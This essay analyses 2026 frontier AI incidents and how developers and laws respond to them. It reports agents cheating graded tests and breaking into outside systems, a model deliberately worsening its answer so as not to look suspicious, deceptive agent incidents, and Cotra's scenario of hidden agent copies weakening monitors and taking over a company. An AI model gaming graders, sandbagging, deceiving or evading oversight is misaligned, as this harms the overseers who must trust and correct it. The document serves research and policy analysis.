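Caring so much about a scorer is an example of reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model works out what will earn a high reward and acts on that. OpenAI's agents showed both reward-seeking and reward hacking, but each can occur without the other. The boat that went in circles for points was reward hacking without reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to catch it is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and it might cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

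Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that seeks its grader's approval usually acts like one that follows its developer's intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that did not include safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

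| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. On a set of coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. The results changed much less when the researchers set other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. This is good evidence that training made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not just more likely to follow anything it had read.

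The evidence from o3 is weaker for the models people use, since o3 had not yet had its safety training. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. OpenAI's research model was working on a graded test, where reward-seeking is most likely to appear.

The paper reports related behaviour at Anthropic. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would check and shaped its work accordingly. A Claude Mythos model got hold of answers it was not supposed to see, then deliberately made its solution worse because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Bronson Schoen, one of the paper's authors, argued in a forum comment that Claude models look better than o3 in such tests because they have had safety training, and that earlier versions of Claude behave much like o3. If he is right, the training that makes models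 capable has the same side effect at both companies, and safety training hides or removes some of it.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the result for o3, but it is evidence against the claim that rewarding a model for correct answers always makes it a reward-seeker.

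METR's count of incidents shows that misbehaviour by agents was already common before July, though it is weaker evidence of the cause. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of METR's findings, about 25 of the 44 incidents involved deception, and in five of these the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely. These incidents cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well. A more useful figure comes from METR's tests with tasks of eight hours or more, where agents had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared successful. This suggests that long tasks lead to cheating in general, as they did at OpenAI.

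### Why cheating spreads during training

A simple model shows how cheating can spread without anyone wanting it to. Let *p* be the share of a model's attempts that involve cheating. Suppose that cheating earns a reward with probability *c* and honest work with probability *h*, and let *m* be the average of the two, weighted by how often the model does each. If each round of training makes the model repeat its attempts in proportion to their success, the new share of cheating is:

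*p* + *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*c* − *h*) ÷ *m*

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads in a population. The share grows whenever cheating pays better than honest work. Suppose that the model cheats in 10% of its attempts at first, and that honest work succeeds 30% of the time:

| How often cheating earns the reward | Share of cheating at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
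|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

Real training adjusts an AI model's weights rather than copying successful attempts, so only the direction of these numbers is meaningful. The simplified model would apply to any developer that rewards results, but the outcome depends on how often cheating goes undetected, which each developer can act to reduce.

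Training can also spread a habit that earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation that rewarded actions only for their quality and varied how closely a second trait was associated with quality. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. Leaving notes for other agents might have spread this way at OpenAI, if the agents that left notes also happened to be the ones that succeeded. A developer could therefore remove every reward for misconduct and still end up with a model that misbehaves.

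Reward-seeking may have a further advantage, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a trick for one coding test is useless on the next. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* therefore suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Developers vary their training to make models more useful, so the same practice may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, provides a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

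The remedy is also harder than the bottom row of the table suggests. If a developer catches and punishes most cheating, a model that cheats out of habit will lose the habit. A reward-seeking model may instead learn which kinds of cheating the grader catches. It would then do well in training while keeping its underlying strategy, which Højmark and colleagues warn that training could not penalise.

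So the failure has a plausible general cause, with some experimental support. If this explanation is right, other developers' models will tend to cheat when honest work fails, and how strongly will depend on how well each developer designs its training. It does not imply that they will all attack other companies.

### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, reached a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay. She wrote that the intrusion felt more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases mostly involved a single agent that altered a test or looked at an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them, and they went to great lengths to hide their cheating.

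Cotra fears that another jump of this size would give agents a reason to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. In August she thought frontier agents would probably be able to do this within six months. The hidden agents could then weaken the systems meant to find them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the hidden agents might gain control of the company and the development of its future models. By then, governments and armed forces might also depend on those models. Cotra's six-month estimate covers only the ability to run secret copies, and she did not predict a takeover by early 2027.

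Her estimate is hard to assess because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. It also compares only two points in time, and the later one comes from a test with impossible tasks, enormous budgets and few of OpenAI's usual safeguards. Part of the jump may come from those conditions rather than from a change in what models are inclined to do.

The agents' aims also differed greatly from those in Cotra's scenario. They were trying to pass a test, whereas a group trying to take over a company would need an aim that lasted beyond the test and a reason to hide from people. The agents in July did not stay hidden. They knocked out a shared service and set off alerts, and they could carry on largely because OpenAI's staff did not understand what they were seeing. Each later step in her scenario also requires the company to keep missing such signs, but OpenAI now expects its staff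 to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

Cotra accepts that the agents made little effort to hide. She replies that they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer, and that a better-hidden group might give no warning. This worry is reasonable, and agents that pass their work on to successors make it more serious. But it concerns how bad a repeat could be, and the July evidence does not show that such a repeat is likely. It can be a good reason to investigate quickly, even for someone who does not accept her estimate of how far along the path AI has come.

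### Results that could separate the two explanations

More incidents will not settle the question by themselves, because each will have its own mixture of bad luck, bad management and bad training. Experiments that change one thing at a time would be more informative:

| Experiment | Result that would point to OpenAI's practice | Result that would point to frontier training in general |
|---|---|---|
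| Give several companies' models the same impossible tasks, budgets and instructions in a sealed simulation | Most of them stop or report the problem | Most of them go after nearby systems |
| Train two copies of a model, one with the known loopholes and one without | The repaired copy stays within bounds on new tasks | Both copies cheat when honest work fails |
| Repeat the test of beliefs about graders on finished models from several companies | They do what the developer wants, whatever they think the grader rewards | They follow the grader |

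The closest result so far is that Astra did not try to cheat in the simulated tests where GPT-5.6 Sol often did. This suggests that a developer can greatly reduce the behaviour from one model to the next, unless Astra recognised that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a choice between its users and its grader as a test, and chose the users. OpenAI has written that models' awareness of being tested has affected the results of such tests. Changing what a model believes before the test starts, as in the third experiment, partly avoids this problem.

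The second experiment matters most to the case for a halt. Every 737 MAX had the same design fault, and Boeing corrected it. Likewise, a fault common to all frontier models would not justify an indefinite halt if repairing the training removed it. It would justify a pause in training more capable models until developers had made the repair and shown that it worked. If the repaired copy still cheated whenever it thought it could get away with it, developers would have no known fault left to repair, and the case for an industry-wide halt would be much stronger. An outside group would have to run or closely supervise the experiment, because OpenAI holds the training records and has an interest in the result.

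## What has led developers to pause

OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026 without waiting for experiments like these, and restarted its largest run by the end of August. This is the best-documented case of a developer holding back more capable models after an incident. One of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down concerned both misuse and autonomous misbehaviour, so the case doesn't prove that developers stop for misbehaviour but not for misuse.

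### What OpenAI stopped and what continued

OpenAI's slowdown began on 20 July, when the company discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. Part of the slowdown was already over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September post about AI's contribution to its research, the company temporarily shut down the container service used for training, which runs code in separate compartments. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then checked each project before letting it resume.

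OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI did not give exact dates, but its computing records suggest that the pause fell between 20 July and 6 August. Some training of Astra-class models continued during the pause, mostly to test the new security measures.

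The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. According to thezvi, Sam Altman said the slowdown would affect later releases but that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon.

OpenAI also greatly expanded its monitoring. Detectors now read a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It requires monitoring of Astra whenever that model uses tools.

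OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models it covers. If the company monitored half of the computing it uses to run models, it would need about 10% more.

Monitoring is expensive, and it may become less effective over time. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, because newer models can do more without writing it out and are getting better at manipulating it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, asked whether a model might learn to fool the monitor if training continues after the monitor stops an agent. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company was still working out the details.

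### Two reasons that arrived at different times

The intrusion came before OpenAI's other stated reason for the slowdown, early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company had concluded the night before, after running tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule this out. By then the two-week pause was apparently over or nearly over, so the evidence about Astra probably did not cause it.

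| What OpenAI held back | When | Most likely reason | Harm it would help prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using the internet in research clusters | From about 20 July, with projects resuming one at a time | The intrusion | Mainly autonomous misbehaviour |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, apparently between 20 July and 6 August | The intrusion | Mainly autonomous misbehaviour |
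| Work on Astra that did not meet new security standards | From 7 August | Astra's hacking ability | Both |
| The largest planned run | Until 28 August | Both reasons | Both |

Astra's ability would have been a reason to slow down even without the intrusion, because a model at the Critical level is dangerous whether a person or the model chooses its target. OpenAI therefore planned for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. The restrictions of 7 August included stronger protection and encryption for Astra's weights, which would hinder both thieves and a misbehaving model.

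Even the intrusion had implications for misuse. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post, quotes a commentator called vogel, who points out that a hacker who got past a model's filters could deliberately cause the same kind of break-in. In vogel's view, the incidents are much weaker evidence about models' goals. The earlier evidence on training gives some reason to disagree, but the point about hackers is valid regardless.

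OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much each reason mattered. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. In September it presented the pause in reinforcement learning as a response to the Hugging Face incident. Altman had also cited misalignment in unreleased models, which thezvi suspects was the main reason. If so, misbehaviour mattered more than OpenAI's announcement suggests. Misbehaviour would still not explain the restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI tied to the model's abilities.

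### Commercial and political motives

A sceptic might see OpenAI's pause as a respectable excuse for its difficulties. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that Altman admitted to falling behind on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of existing data. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, while OpenAI's was roughly $40 billion. OpenAI had also filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and investors might prefer to hear that a company is being careful than that it is struggling.

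This could explain why OpenAI publicised the slowdown, but it is a poor explanation for how the slowdown began. OpenAI shut down its container service when it discovered that agents had broken into its systems, and any company would have had a security reason to do that. A pause in July also could not explain revenue that was already behind.

Developers may have had commercial reasons to favour safety anyway. Joshua Saxe, quoted by thezvi, argued that no rational company wants to train models that keep hacking their containers, work against its interests and expose it to lawsuits. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that "Safety is the product", because OpenAI will not last if its products are unreliable.

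Developers may have a selfish reason to treat the two kinds of harm differently. If a model attacked someone on its own initiative, its developer would get most of the blame, and the same fault might also make the model worse at ordinary work. If a customer misused the model, the developer could blame the customer and keep selling the model to everyone else. If so, a difference in how companies respond would reflect which harm hurts them more, and would be weak evidence about which harm better justifies a halt.

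Political pressure from Senator Bernie Sanders is unlikely to have prompted OpenAI's restrictions on Astra or its two-week pause. Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on about 10 August, threatening Senate action if they did not act themselves, and TechSpot wondered how much this had influenced OpenAI. When he wrote, OpenAI had already imposed the restrictions, and the pause had apparently ended. The letter might still have affected the announcement, or how long the largest run stayed on hold.

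The slowdown also disrupted less of OpenAI's research than the announcement might suggest. In the week after 7 August, the computing assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise for other models made up for about 85% of that fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had only about a quarter of this computing before the slowdown, and that the total fell by roughly 2%. OpenAI concluded that researchers will find other uses for computing when new controls block one.

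The shutdown on 20 July had a bigger effect. OpenAI reports that the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while its teams adapted to the new restrictions, but it gives no percentage. Stopping a shared service reduced training, whereas restricting one model had mostly moved it elsewhere. Whether a halt slows the development of dangerous abilities therefore depends partly on what the developer does with the computing it frees.

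### How the slowdown ended

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after the company and the outside investigators published their reports on the intrusion. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted about five and a half weeks. On 1 September, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

In August OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the run. In its post explaining the restart, the company cited new safety and security requirements for the training environment. It also reported encouraging tests of Astra, including the simulated ones in which the model never tried to cheat, but it did not say what evidence of alignment the large run had to produce or how much would have been enough. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI corrected the fault or mainly strengthened the containment around the model.

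OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical and less than four weeks after the first warning. It limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give approved defenders access later. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on its filters and on monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be acting without authority. OpenAI warned that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

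When OpenAI was ready to release the model, it used access controls to address the danger of misuse, much as supporters of such controls would advise. But it had also held back work on Astra during development. Its conduct fits neither the view that misuse never justifies stopping nor the view that misuse by people and misbehaviour by models always call for the same remedy.

Pachocki published his essay three days after the release. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed "for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* contrasted this with OpenAI's report, published the same day as the essay, that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day they worked themselves. OpenAI's president,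 Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development".

Pachocki also doubts that the distinction between misuse and autonomous misbehaviour will last. He expects a very capable agent with malicious instructions to go beyond what its operator intended, and perhaps do something worse. If he is right, developers will find it harder to say whether they are pausing because of misuse or misbehaviour.

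### Incidents that did not lead to a pause

Anthropic responded to the 2025 spying campaign by banning accounts and improving detection, and announced no pause in training. This contrast with OpenAI is the main evidence that developers treat misuse more leniently than misbehaviour by models. But the two companies were dealing with different models almost a year apart, and the campaign would not have required a halt even under OpenAI's rules.

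Anthropic's later conduct is a better test because it shows how one company responded to both kinds of incident. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. These incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, and Anthropic regarded them mainly as operational failures. Even so, Anthropic did not pause after misuse or after its models acted against real targets by mistake. Policy on pausing may differ more between companies than between kinds of incident.

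Anthropic had pledged to pause in circumstances like OpenAI's, but it withdrew the pledge in February. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises Anthropic's argument that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals race ahead. That argument applies to both misuse by people and misbehaviour by AI models.

OpenAI has also faced a concern about misuse without pausing development. In June 2025 its models were approaching the High level in biology, where the main concern is that they could help people make weapons. The company responded with stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. Its rules require a halt only at Critical, the next level up, so this case does not show that it would have continued regardless of the danger.

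Fear of misuse has since led to the pauses in cryptography research, but those followed a government request, whereas OpenAI's summer pause was voluntary.

The public record may leave out other pauses. thezvi notes that Anthropic had to rewind part of the training of its Mythos model because of an alignment mistake, and assumes that every developer has had failed runs. Going back to an earlier version delays development, as a pause does, but companies rarely announce it, so they may be responding to misbehaviour in training much more often than outsiders realise.

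### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI named its models as the source of the intrusion, employees of several AI companies published their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In the text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they express hope that AI could greatly improve the future but warn that leading companies may be close to automating AI research. They write that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

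The signatories argue that society may therefore need a way to gain time. They want the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

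A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The signatories were still a small minority of employees, about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's by one rough count based on LinkedIn figures.

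The statement gives as its reason what might happen once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. It names no incident and does not mention misuse. The concern is closer to losing control of AI than to criminal use, but a rapid acceleration in AI progress could also give criminals better tools before defenders were ready.

The intrusion probably helped the statement attract support, though nobody can say by how much. Nolan describes alarm about it inside the companies, and one signatory from OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown the need to spend more on alignment. Another OpenAI employee, Micah Carroll, worried that each new model would raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment. But only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, so most gave no reason beyond the text they signed.

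The text is also vague about the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's escapes from test environments or the replacement of humanity. thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, since it let people sign without agreeing on the danger. The number of signatures is therefore not a measure of how many employees would support a halt after a particular kind of incident.

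### How much a few cases can show

Put simply, one autonomous incident on the public record led a developer to pause training, and misuse incidents did not. This is weak evidence that the cause of an incident affects whether developers pause. The 2025 campaign, the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's test incidents can be counted as three cases, one of which was misuse. If exactly one of the three had to lead to a pause, and the cause made no difference, the pause would still have had a two-in-three chance of following a case other than misuse.

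Adding more cases of misuse makes the pattern look stronger. Ten further campaigns that led to no pause would lower the chance of the same result to two in thirteen, or about 15%. But if Anthropic handled most of those campaigns under one policy, they would be close to a single decision repeated ten times. The number of cases also depends on who counts them, since one investigator may group into three campaigns what another lists as ten.

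OpenAI's example shows that a leading developer can stop some of its most important training within days, without a law requiring it, and resume a few weeks later. It is much weaker evidence that other developers would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay to Astra as possibly the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. Without an earlier example for comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the incident from the effects of OpenAI's rules, finances and leaders.

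No developer has publicly faced a more revealing case, in which criminals carry out a serious attack using a model at the Critical level that follows their instructions throughout. The developer would have no misbehaviour by the model to correct, and it might be able to ban everyone involved. If it still paused training its next model, that would be good evidence that developers treat misuse alone as a reason to stop.

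## How laws and company rules treat the two kinds

No American law required OpenAI to stop training after the Hugging Face intrusion, or Anthropic to stop after the 2025 spying campaign. The main state laws on frontier AI require companies to report the worst incidents. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model, and a bill before the US Congress would give the American government a similar power. Rules for halting development itself are mainly voluntary, such as those in OpenAI's own policy and in a European code that companies choose to sign.

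### State laws in California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

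| Incident | Kind of harm it covers | How bad it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or taking them | Mainly misuse | Someone dies or is injured |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Both | On the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Mainly autonomous misbehaviour | Someone dies or is injured |
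| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Mainly autonomous misbehaviour | No harm needed, but the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Booth reported that companies have to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That is roughly true of the second and fourth kinds of incident, but companies have to disclose the other two kinds even if they cause only a single injury.

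The second kind of rule covers both misuse and misbehaviour. Under it, a catastrophic risk has to come from a model doing one of three things. The model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is normally misuse. It may evade the control of its developer or user, which is normally misbehaviour. Or it may carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", whether it acts on its own initiative or a criminal starts it and then leaves it alone.

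California's law does not seem to cover a cyberattack that people supervise. GTG-1002's operators approved each important step, so on a plain reading their campaign would not have counted as a catastrophic risk however much damage it did. A court might decide that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful" oversight, but that is not in the text. For hacking, the law's coverage therefore depends more on how closely people supervised the model than on who chose the harm.

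SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a model or a training run. But it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, which could turn a voluntary promise to halt into a legal duty. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. That document commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it omits the explicit promise to halt development found in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a developer that misrepresented its policy on halting might still break the law.

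New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law.

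The New York law contains one ban on development. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers details such as ownership, addresses and contacts, so a developer could file it the day after a disastrous incident and continue development. The law also lets developers argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. That argument is easier to make after misuse, because there is an attacker to blame.

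### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has a broader definition of a serious incident. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

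In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither rule depends on whether a person or a model chose the harm. The Commission's powers apply to models on the market and do not amount to a general power to halt development.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. It lists four main risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The first three mainly involve people misusing a model. Companies that sign the code agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. In principle, either kind of harm could therefore stop development, but the company makes the first judgment about its own model.

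OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both this code and SB 53. The framework defines loss of control as an "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and divides the risk into three tiers. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection, including detection by people or systems that read its written reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The framework's tiers for hacking are firmer, and the top one uses the same wording as the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

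### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if a company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), these companies would have to be able to stop a system running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. They would also have to report four kinds of event to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of them:

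- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

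After such an event, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as limiting the system's speed, user access or computing power. Lieu, in *AI already too powerful*, described the aim as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

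The bill treats autonomous misbehaviour much more strictly than misuse. It sets no minimum damage for concealment or loss of control, so a model that pursued its own goal could trigger a shutdown order before it hurt anyone. Misuse might count under the second item, because a developer does not intend its model to help criminals. However, the bill's phrase "unintended by a developer or operator" would have to cover conduct that the operator wanted, and the attack would have to reach the threshold for deaths or damage. For ordinary misuse, the bill mainly requires companies to be able to suspend the accounts involved. This is close to the view that only autonomous misbehaviour justifies drastic action, although the drastic action here is shutting down an existing model.

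The sponsors were worried about both kinds of harm. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Hugging Face intrusion and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut both models down. But a dangerous ability is not one of the four reportable events, so the government could not have used the bill's emergency power instead of the export law in June. The order that month shows that the government can already take a model out of service over fear of misuse, under a law that Congress did not write for this purpose.

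The Hugging Face intrusion probably would not have triggered the emergency power either. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means searching for a system's flaws using an attacker's methods. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was on sale to the public, but its agents were part of the same test.

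A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But OpenAI would have a good reply, because the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the drafters cannot have had this case in mind.

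Excluding some tests is sensible because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and companies would have a reason to test less if every time they succeeded could lead to a shutdown order. This reason no longer applies once a test reaches a real company's servers. Congress could solve the problem by exempting only tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. On 19 November one of its sponsors published a summary of a version that would let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones, but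 the sponsors had not yet published the text of that version.

### Company thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical levels for three abilities: biological and chemical work, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The High level can restrict release, and the Critical level can halt development.

A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can, without human help, develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Both tests apply whether a person or the model chose the target.

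The other two abilities can also lead to a halt. In biology, one way a model can reach Critical is by helping an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents. This is mainly a danger of misuse. In self-improvement, one way is by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. OpenAI fears that it could then fail to notice new risks, including risks to human control of the model.

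But OpenAI's framework does not require a halt just because a model is disobedient. Its "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet treat as grounds for a halt, include acting for long periods without human direction, undermining safeguards, and surviving and copying itself outside human control. The last of these applies "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative", so here too it makes no difference whether a person or the model chose the action. A model that constantly ignored its instructions but was mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research would not trigger a halt, which is a serious gap for anyone who thinks misalignment is the best reason to stop.

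In the framework, OpenAI anticipated part of what happened in July. Under High hacking ability, it warns that a model able to act for long periods and bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's defences against every other risk. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, and OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the test without its usual monitoring. Whether a test counts as deployment is debatable, but the purpose of the rule clearly applied.

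The promise to halt is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI has to specify standards that would be good enough, and if it had already done so, it could reach the threshold without having to stop for that reason. It would still need adequate safeguards during development, but its own leaders decide whether it has them, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates back to 2023. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed a broader approach and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The new version could turn that requirement into a threshold for halting development, which would partly close the gap in the rules on disobedient models.

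Anthropic's policy used to be closer to OpenAI's. Its 2025 version had thresholds for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for automating AI research, but none for hacking. If a model crossed a threshold and Anthropic could not make it safe enough, the company was prepared to pause training. Anthropic withdrew that pledge in February 2026, so crossing a threshold no longer automatically leads to a pause, whether the danger is misuse or misbehaviour. In August the company was working on new tests to account for recent hacking abilities, according to Axios.

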